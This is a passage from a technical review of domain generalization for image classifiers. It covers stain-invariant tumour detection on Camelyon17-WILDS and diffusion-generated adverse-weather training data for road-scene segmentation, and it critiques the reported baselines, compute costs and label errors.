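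| ARM | 62.1 ± 6.4 | 47.9 ± 0.3 |
| CORAL | 59.2 ± 15.1 | 49.6 ± 0.5 |
| MBDG | 94.8 ± 0.4 | 52.3 ± 0.5 |

On tissue images, MBDG beat ERM by 21.5 points, and its results hardly varied over ten runs. ERM's results had a spread of 9.9 points, so an engineer who trains with it could easily get 65% or 80% by chance. MBDG's greater stability therefore matters almost as much as its higher average.

MBDG gained only one point on FMoW-WILDS, where the task is to identify land use from overhead images. The gain is larger than the variation between runs, but *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that minor changes to the training settings raised the FMoW baseline by a relatively large margin. MBDG's gain is probably small because of the kind of shift in this dataset. *WILDS ICML*, a slide presentation of the benchmark, gives an accuracy of 55.7% in the Americas and 32.3% in Africa. A school in one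 region may have a different layout from a school in another, and changing the colour or light in an image can't turn one layout into the other.

Two other collections fit this pattern. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, MBDG averaged 85.6%, compared with 83.7% for the best baseline. On VLCS, whose four domains differ much less in style, MBDG averaged 77.9%, slightly below CORAL's 78.7%.

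### How much weight the 94.8% can bear

Robey and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy at the fourth hospital, the benchmark's out-of-distribution validation set. WILDS allows this, and the Camelyon17 baselines, which they copied from the WILDS paper, were tuned similarly. However, the method therefore needed labelled slides from four hospitals rather than three.

Accuracy at the fourth hospital, used for validation, also may not predict accuracy at the fifth, used for testing. Wizwand's *Tumor Detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (val)*, a web page that collects published scores, lists validation accuracies of 86.3% for CORAL, 86.2% for IRM and 84.3% for ERM. At the test hospital, ERM scored highest, followed by IRM and then CORAL. All ten MBDG runs used the settings picked by validation, so the spread of 0.4 points does not include chance variation from picking those settings.

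The baseline is a bigger worry because published ERM accuracies on this dataset vary widely. Wizwand's *Classification on Camelyon17 (test)* includes a 2023 entry of 90.2% for ERM with different tuning. If that figure comes from the same test, MBDG's advantage over a well-tuned ERM classifier is below five points. Wizwand's scores are second-hand and may use different splits, so they justify rerunning the baseline but not correcting the table.

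### What the constraint and the translator each contribute

To test whether G has to be a learned network, Robey and colleagues kept the invariance constraint but replaced G with standard image changes: brightness and contrast, colour jitter, and three versions of RandAugment, which applies random operations from a fixed list. The three versions used all the operations, only the geometric ones, or only the colour ones. MUNIT gave the highest accuracy at unseen hospitals, but the researchers describe the results with standard changes as strong too. A good part of the 21.5 points therefore seems to come from requiring invariance to some reasonable set of changes, with the learned stains adding to the gain.

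The Camelyon17 experiments don't include the opposite test, which would keep the learned G and drop the constraint. The ColoredMNIST experiments do include it. ColoredMNIST is a set of red and green digits in which colour predicts the label, but the relationship is reversed in one of the three domains. Label noise limits the best possible accuracy to 75%.

| Method | Reversed colours | Average of three domains |
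| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| Labelled translations, no constraint | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Labelled translations and a fixed λ | 27.2 | 58.1 |
| Labelled translations and an updated λ | 33.2 | 59.0 |
| MBDG | 63.5 | 68.5 |

This dataset breaks the second assumption because the colour depends on the label, but MBDG still came close to the limit. G turned red digits green without changing their shape, so the constraint made colour useless for predicting the label.

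Robey and colleagues take the result for the fixed λ as evidence for updating it. However, that variant differs from MBDG in a second way, because it also trains on labelled translations. These seem to matter more than fixing λ, since adding them while still updating λ lowered performance on the reversed colours by 30 points (fourth row). It is unclear why, because correct labels on recoloured digits should also discourage a classifier from relying on colour. A fairer comparison would fix λ without adding labelled translations.

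They also measured how much each classifier's output changed when G restained the Camelyon17 training patches. MBDG's output changed little, while the outputs of ERM and IRM changed far more. Although IRM was designed to find features that predict equally well everywhere, it had not learned to ignore stain even within the hospitals it trained on. For MBDG, the measurement mainly confirms that the optimization worked, because it uses the same patches and the same G that MBDG was trained with. The measurement also doesn't assess accuracy, since a classifier that gave every patch the same answer would get a perfect score.

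### Jitter, normalization and generated stains

Pathology researchers had other ways to handle stain differences before MBDG. Stain normalization recolours every image to match a reference. It adds a step at test time, can introduce artefacts, and depends on the choice of reference. Colour jitter instead changes the colours of training images at random, so the classifier can be used on new slides without recolouring them.

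*Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) replaced the jitter with a GAN called HistAuGAN. Like MUNIT, it separates the tissue's structure from its appearance. Its appearance setting combines a random code of eight numbers, for variation within a laboratory, with a vector that selects the laboratory. Intermediate values of the vector give stains between those of two laboratories. During training, HistAuGAN restained half of the images at random and kept their labels, so the procedure is closely related to MDA.

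They trained classifiers on one Camelyon17 centre at a time and tested them on the other four. HistAuGAN beat colour jitter at every test centre, and its results varied less between centres. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which suits data where tumours are rare. Its standard deviation across test centres was 0.08 with HistAuGAN, 0.14 with jitter and 0.22 with only flips and rotations.

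Wagner and colleagues trained the generator they released on images from all five centres. If the classification test also used this generator, their method had access to unlabelled images from the test centres, an advantage that MBDG did not have. *A Laplacian Pyramid Based Generative H&E Stain Augmentation Network* (2023) describes a later generator that can transfer stain between arbitrary slides.

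Wagner and colleagues also had a pathologist compare original and restained tiles:

| Tissue | Hard to tell apart | Some changes, diagnosis unaffected | Unusable for diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lymph node | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Breast (not used to train the generator) | 14 | 4 | 2 |

Five of the 40 tiles (12.5%) were unusable, though with so few tiles the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. An unusable tile does not necessarily have the wrong label, but the rate is high enough to make a worst-case search risky. If 12.5% of random stains were faulty for every image, choosing the hardest of ten would select a faulty one up to 74% of the time. Random sampling, as in HistAuGAN and MBDG, would select one 12.5% of the time.

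### Searching for the worst stain

Unlike snow, stain has an approximate formula. According to the Beer–Lambert law, the colour of pixel j is

$$I_j=I_0\exp(-W h_j)$$

I₀ is the brightness of the light without tissue, h_j contains the amounts of hematoxylin and eosin at that pixel, and each column of W describes the colour one dye absorbs. Standard software can estimate W and h_j from an image. Changing them slightly and recomputing the image gives a hand-written G.

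*Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) presents CASA, which searches this space with five PGD steps per batch and trains on the stain that raises the loss most. CASA is close to MAT, but with a physical formula in place of the translation network. The table shows some of the methods Hong tested on Camelyon17-WILDS with five seeds. HED jitter randomly changes the amounts of dye, and AdvST searches for the worst change in general image properties such as hue, contrast and sharpness.

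| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CASA | 93.9 ± 1.6 | 84.9 ± 0.9 |
| HED jitter, strong | 88.4 ± 7.3 | 76.1 ± 13.5 |
| HED jitter, light | 80.4 ± 6.6 | 66.1 ± 10.3 |
| Stain normalization | 78.0 ± 14.7 | 46.0 ± 17.5 |
| ERM | 63.9 ± 11.3 | 36.1 ± 9.4 |
| AdvST | 56.4 ± 7.1 | 31.7 ± 14.9 |

These averages count each slide equally, so they aren't directly comparable with MBDG's 94.8%, and Hong did not test a learned translator.

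The results don't quite support Hong's conclusion that adversarial stains beat random ones in the same space. HED jitter represents stain differently from CASA and has a different range, so the adversarial search is only one of several differences between them. If the spreads are standard deviations, two equally good methods would also show a gap of 5.5 points by chance about one time in six. Random draws from CASA's own range would be the right comparison. The AdvST result is still a useful warning, since a worst-case search over the wrong kind of change did no better than ERM.

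CASA sets its range from 1,000 training images, using a statistical bound meant to ensure that at least 95% of new values fall inside the range. The bound assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the training images, which may not be true for a new hospital. For variation between hospitals, the sample size is also three, not 1,000. The range is wide enough to let the search cut the amount of a dye to about 1% of its original value or nearly double it, and nuclei with almost no hematoxylin would be hard for anyone to see.

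### Pathology foundation models

Pathology foundation models are now the main alternative to learned models of stain variation. These large networks learn from huge collections of slides before they are trained to detect a particular tumour. Wizwand's *Tile-level classification on WILDS-CAM17* lists balanced accuracies from April 2025 of 98.3% for UNI, 97.1% for Virchow, 96.0% for CTransPath and 91.1% for CONCH. The classes in Camelyon17-WILDS are balanced, so these figures should be close to ordinary accuracy.

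The best methods that train a DenseNet-121 score within a few points of one another. In a July 2024 comparison on Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, ContriMix scores 94.6%, MBDG 93.3% and ERM with a targeted augmentation 92.1%. The targeted augmentation randomizes only features that vary between hospitals and shouldn't affect the diagnosis. MBDG leads this simpler method by only 1.2 points, so a well-chosen hand-written change achieves most of what the translator does, as with brightness on house numbers.

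Comparisons between models trained from scratch and pretrained foundation models need care. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) still trains from scratch on Camelyon17-WILDS and leaves out foundation models because their scale of pretraining and supervision differ. It also warns that results on the original 96-pixel patches differ from those on rescaled ones. But UNI, a pretrained model, makes a third as many errors as MBDG's best result, so a hospital that wants a working tumour detector has little reason to train from scratch.

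None of the listed foundation-model results includes a learned stain translator. Adding one could raise UNI's score on this test by at most 1.7 points. It might help more with a model like CONCH, which scores below MBDG, or with a stain or tissue that is rare in the pretraining slides. The invariance constraint would be easy to try in these cases, because a team could keep the large network fixed and train only a small classifier on its outputs for original and restained patches.

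## Diffusion translators and road scenes

A large pretrained text-to-image diffusion model can also replace the translator. MUNIT has to learn each condition from images that show it. The diffusion model has already learned what snow, fog and night look like from captioned pictures, so an engineer can describe the condition in words instead of collecting images for domain B.

Diffusion translators make an image in many passes instead of one, so a worst-case search takes a lot of computation. Several teams have used them on road scenes, where the classifier often has to label every pixel and small translation errors do more damage.

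### From a clear street to a snowy one

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. During its training, a program mixes each picture x₀ with random noise ε:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\xi_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\xi_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number ξ_t falls from almost 1 (a clean picture) to almost 0 (pure noise) as t grows. The network ε_θ learns to estimate the noise from x_t and a caption c. Subtracting its estimate gives a guess at the clean picture:

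$$\hat{x}_{0}=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\xi_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)}{\sqrt{\xi_t}}$$

The network's guess is blurry when its input is very noisy, so a sampler mixes the guess with slightly less noise, runs the network again, and repeats until no noise is left.

Starting from pure noise would produce a new street with new labels. To translate an existing photograph, the model needs some other tie to it:

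- SDEdit starts from the photograph with noise added. More noise allows a larger change.
- ControlNet adds an input such as a depth map or a map of labels. The model then draws a new street with the same layout, without using the original pixels.
- Instruction-based editing gives the network the photograph itself along with a command such as "change the season to winter with snow".
- Inpainting keeps the pixels of the labelled object and regenerates the rest.

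Noise hides fine detail before it hides large shapes. With SDEdit, a distant speed limit sign may keep its round outline but lose its digits, and the model then has to fill in plausible digits that may differ from the originals.

### A much larger space of settings

Several things now play the part of δ: the random starting noise, the caption, the amount of noise that SDEdit adds, and the guidance scale. The guidance scale λ exaggerates the effect of the caption by comparing two noise estimates, one made with the caption and one without it:

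$$\tilde\varepsilon=(1+\lambda)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\lambda\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t)$$

With MUNIT, Robey and colleagues could search a space of two or eight numbers. Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, represents a 512 by 512 pixel picture with 16,384 numbers, so its starting noise also has 16,384. Most of these numbers affect details such as the position of a snowflake, and hardly any single one controls how hard it snows. Random draws of the noise still give varied pictures, but a few draws are no longer enough to estimate the worst case well.

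Diffusion models allow a simple severity control. *CNS-Bench* (2025) continuously varies the strength of each change in images from a diffusion model and filters out faulty images. It uses the images to test classifiers, not to train them.

### The cost of a gradient search

Each step of MAT's gradient search backpropagates through a single decoder with MUNIT, but through every denoising step with a diffusion model. The table gives the estimated compute in units of one forward pass through MUNIT's decoder. The estimates assume that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, that one pass through the diffusion network takes as much as one through the decoder, and that guidance doubles the number of passes. They exclude the classifier's compute.

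| | MUNIT | Diffusion, 5 steps | Diffusion, 25 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One random translation | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| One gradient step on δ | 3 | 30 | 150 |
| Ten gradient steps on δ | 30 | 300 | 1,500 |

The second assumption probably favours diffusion, because its networks are usually much larger than MUNIT's decoder. The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of every denoising step, so the program must store or recompute them.

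Ten gradient steps take 30 times as much computation as a random draw with either translator, but the translators differ in whether that computation is practical. The Lincoln Laboratory's training on CURE-TSR would need about 2 million searches, or 2.9 billion passes with 25 denoising steps. At an assumed 50 passes per second, this would take one graphics processor almost two years, compared with about three weeks for random translations.

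### Pixel labels are easier to break

For semantic segmentation, the usual score for a class such as road or pole is intersection over union (IoU):

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of pixels correctly labeled as that class, FP the number wrongly labeled as it, and FN the number of its pixels that were missed. The mean over all classes (mIoU) gives poles as much weight as roads, although poles cover far fewer pixels.

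If a translator moves a stop sign two pixels to the left, the image's label "stop sign" is still correct. But if it moves a pole four pixels wide by the same distance, the old and new positions share only two of the six pixels they span, so even a perfect segmentation of the new image would have an IoU of 33% against the old labels. For a car 100 pixels wide, the IoU would be 96%. The translator could also remove a pedestrian, and the old labels would then train the network to find one on an empty pavement.

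In *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models*, Yeo, Atanov and colleagues (2024) found that a ControlNet conditioned on label maps did not follow the maps accurately enough to be useful for training.

### Cityscape-Adverse and its label checks

In *Cityscape-Adverse*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) used instruction-based editing instead. They started with Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street photographs, and used a pretrained model called CosXLEdit to make eight versions of each one: rainy, foggy, spring, autumn, snowy, sunny, night and dawn. They kept the original labels and did not search for hard images. Because the edited versions were made before training, the method resembles MDA with a fixed set of draws.

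People checked the 4,000 edited validation images for realism and for changes that would make the labels wrong. They accepted 98% overall, with rates ranging from 93.2% for autumn to 100% for sunny, night and dawn. Among the rejected images, fog had dissolved part of a person, a flower garden had replaced a road, and trees had appeared in the sky. Nobody checked the 23,800 training images. At the same rejection rate, about 480 of them would be faulty.

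The accepted images may also contain errors. Six segmentation networks trained on the original photographs lost an average of 23.2 points of mIoU on the sunny versions, which is more than at night (17.1) or in rain (12.5) and more than sunshine should cause. The IoU for traffic signs fell from 79.1% to 49.9%, possibly because the translation model redrew small signs in ways that reviewers did not notice. Harsh shadows or exaggerated colours could also explain the drop. Asking people to label a few sunny images from scratch would help to distinguish between these explanations.

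The test on real photographs doesn't depend on the edited images having correct labels. Suryanto and colleagues trained three convolutional networks and three transformers (a newer type of network) and tested them on ACDC's road scenes. The table shows each group's average mIoU after training on the original Cityscapes photographs or the edited ones.

| ACDC images | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, edited | Transformers, original | Transformers, edited |
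| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 44.1 | 49.0 | 54.1 | 59.3 |
| Rain | 49.2 | 50.0 | 56.4 | 55.4 |
| Fog | 64.3 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 72.4 |
| Night | 15.8 | 34.6 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
| Average | 43.3 | 49.7 | 52.5 | 56.9 |

These are gains in real bad weather, which the CURE-TSR experiments could not measure. But most of the average gain comes from night scenes, where the original networks performed very poorly. Results on snow improved by about five points, while results on rain hardly changed for the convolutional networks and got slightly worse for the transformers. The comparison also lacks a baseline with simple hand-written changes, such as darkening the picture.

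An older diffusion method, GenVal, made the networks worse. It describes a photograph in words and then generates a new one from the description and the label map, so it loses much of the original. DeepLabV3+, one of the convolutional networks, scored 42.6% with the original photographs, 30.3% with GenVal's pictures and 48.9% with CosXLEdit's. Adding the originals to GenVal's pictures raised the score only to 37.3%. GenVal's pictures look like streets but don't quite match their labels, which seems to do more harm than noise, since a useless translator did almost no harm in the snapshot experiment on house numbers. Suryanto and colleagues ran GenVal themselves with changed prompts, so its developers might have got better results.

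### Simulation, diffusion and a GAN

At Bosch, the engineers behind *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* used diffusion only to prepare training data for a faster translator. Their pipeline has five stages:

1. CARLA, a driving simulator, records a drive in clear weather and replays it with the same vehicles and pedestrians in fog, rain or darkness. This gives exactly matched pairs with correct labels.
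2. A diffusion model called ALDM draws a more realistic picture from each simulated label map. It takes 25 denoising steps and uses three random seeds per map, with a prompt for each kind of weather. It can also draw snow, which CARLA can't.
3. A program blends the diffusion picture with the simulated one to limit hallucinations.
4. DAUNIT, a GAN, learns from the matched images to change the weather. One in ten of its clear training images is a real photograph.
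5. DAUNIT translates real clear photographs from ACDC, and the segmentation network trains on the results with the original labels.

The blending stage computes each pixel as

$$I_B=w\,I_D+(1-w)\,I_S$$

where I_D is the diffusion picture, I_S is the simulated one, and w depends on the object. Buildings, plants and sky take 90% of their colour from the diffusion picture. Pedestrians and cyclists take 30%, and cars and traffic lights only 10%, because ALDM tends to draw them badly. This protects the labels of the objects that matter most to a driver, but it also means that those objects gain the least realism from diffusion.

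Blending seems necessary. In an object detection test, average precision fell from 29.9% to 20.6% when ALDM's unblended images were added to the simulated training images.

The pipeline samples seeds and weather settings without using the classifier's loss. Its final translator, DAUNIT, needs only one pass per image, so a gradient search through it would take far less compute than one through ALDM. But DAUNIT has no random style code like MUNIT's, so the search would have little to vary unless someone added such a code.

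The only real bad-weather images the Bosch engineers used in training were 20 unlabelled frames, for matching colours. For segmentation, they combined hand-written image changes, such as drawing rain streaks and lowering the brightness, with pictures from two versions of the pipeline, one without diffusion and one without the GAN. Every training set also included ACDC's real clear-weather photographs. The table shows mIoU on ACDC.

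| Added training images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Mean of these four | Clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 74.23 | 78.57 |
| Hand-written changes | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 75.31 | 78.20 |
| Full combination | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 75.17 | 81.72 |
| Real bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.14 | 78.82 |

*Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports a gain from 75.09% to 76.48% over all conditions. In bad weather, the full combination did no better than the hand-written changes it included. It outscored them only in clear scenes, by 3.5 points, so the more varied pictures may simply have improved the network in general. Real bad-weather photographs raised the four-condition mean by 3.9 points, about four times as much as the full combination.

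Object detection gave a similar result. The pipeline without diffusion had the highest average precision of the synthetic methods, at 33.0%, compared with 32.5% for hand-written changes and 32.2–32.3% for the versions that combined diffusion with the GAN. Real bad-weather images gave 36.4%. Diffusion made the images look more realistic but did not improve detection.

### Searching for prompts instead of pictures

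Yeo and colleagues searched for hard images, which neither of these road-scene projects did. To reduce computation, they searched for a few prompts that work for many images, so in MAT's terms many images share one δ. A prompt enters Stable Diffusion as a list of numbers for each token (roughly a word), and their program adjusts these numbers by gradient steps until the resulting images have a high loss. Their classification experiments used five or ten tokens and five denoising steps.

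A search over prompts can produce images outside the intended condition, because a diffusion model can generate almost anything. On a bird dataset, prompts chosen only for high loss gave worse results than the prompt "nature" once the training set contained many generated images. Yeo and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards similarity to a description or to a few unlabelled photographs of the test condition. This plays much the same role as domain B does for MUNIT.

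Their experiments on depth estimation, which predicts the distance of every pixel, compare searched prompts with random ones. The table shows one network's average error multiplied by 100, where lower is better. The 3D corruptions account for the scene's shape.

| Added training images | Clear test images | Common corruptions | 3D corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.35 | 4.93 | 4.79 |
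| Random prompts | 2.38 | 4.96 | 4.11 |
| High-loss prompts | 2.49 | 4.36 | 4.02 |
| High-loss prompts with SDEdit | 2.59 | 4.20 | 3.88 |

Search lowered the error on common corruptions by 12% but on 3D corruptions by only 2%, and it slightly raised the error on clear images. SDEdit improved the results on corrupted images further, but nobody tried it with random prompts, so its gain isn't evidence that search helps.

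Repeating the search as the network improved did not help. Eight rounds of search and training gave about the same error as one round with the same number of prompts. This suggests that much of MAT's searching, which it repeats for every batch, may be unnecessary, at least when many images share a prompt.

On photographs from wildlife cameras, searched prompts with guidance towards the test locations raised a ResNet-50's accuracy to 84.0%, from 72.9% with a fixed prompt. The ResNet-50 still reached 83.9% when Yeo and colleagues used prompts found with a vision transformer, so most of its gain doesn't depend on finding its own weaknesses. The transformer, however, scored 77.2% with its own prompts but 72.6% with the ResNet's, slightly below the 73.1% from the fixed prompt.

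Yeo and colleagues compare methods by the number of added images, which leaves out the computation needed to find the prompts. For the wildlife photographs, they used four prompts and up to 10,000 optimisation steps. If each prompt took 10,000 steps with one image per step, the search required 1.2 million passes under the assumptions above. Generating the 2,224 added images would take about 67,000 passes with 15 denoising steps, the number used for depth estimation. The computation used for the search could generate another 40,000 images from ordinary prompts. That might have narrowed the gap, since prompts that described the test locations without using the classifier's loss gained about nine points from more images.

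### Steering each image while it forms

A cheaper search changes the picture during its only pass through the denoising steps. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, train a classifier entirely on generated images. Whenever its accuracy on a small set of real images stops improving, they generate new images that the current classifier finds uncertain. At each denoising step, they add a correction to the noise estimate:

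$$\tilde\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,y)+\omega\,\nabla_{x_t}H\big(f(\hat{x}_{0})\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, y is the requested class, ω sets the strength of the correction, and H is the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. Because the formula uses the current guess x̂₀, the gradient passes through one denoising step instead of the whole chain. With 25 steps, a steered image would take about 150 units, compared with 50 for a random one and 1,500 for a ten-step search.

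On ImageNet's thousand classes, this method gave higher accuracy than training on 13 million unsteered images, while using a tenth as many images. If a steered image takes three times as much computation to generate as an unsteered one, generating the smaller set would take about 30% of the computation. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues also report that steering took up to five times less computation than generating a large pool and keeping only the hard images, an approach closer to MRT.

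This is better evidence for search than any MUNIT experiment gave, but it concerns a different task. The diffusion model generates a new object for each label instead of translating a photograph, and the tests measure general recognition more than resistance to one condition. The theory also assumes that hard examples always have correct labels, which a translator can't guarantee.

Searching for translated images with high entropy instead of high loss offers some protection against wrong labels. Suppose that a translated 60 sign now shows an 80, and the classifier gives 98% probability to 80 and 2% to 60. Its loss for the old label is 3.9, but its entropy is only 0.10. A snowy sign that leaves the classifier evenly split between the two has a loss and an entropy of 0.69, so a search for high entropy would choose it over the mislabeled sign. Yeo and colleagues switched from loss to entropy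 for their wildlife photographs because high-loss prompts sometimes added a second animal, such as an elephant beside a giraffe. But a search for high entropy also misses correctly labeled snowy signs that the classifier misreads with confidence, which are perhaps the most useful ones to train on.

*Towards Robust and Fair Vision Learning in Open-World Environments* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a method closer to MAT. The method shifts a photograph's code in the diffusion model to raise the training loss of CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, and then trains CLIP on the resulting image. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion images as extra data for adversarial training against tiny pixel changes.

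No published study appears to compare search with random sampling of diffusion-translated images using equal computation. A fair test would give both methods the same number of passes and let random sampling use its passes on more images. It could also include a search that needs no gradients. *Adaptive Sensitivity Analysis for Robust Augmentation against Natural Corruptions in Image Segmentation* (2024) measures a network's performance at several strengths of each change, then samples the harder strengths more often. With a diffusion translator, this method would need only ordinary translations at a few levels of snow.
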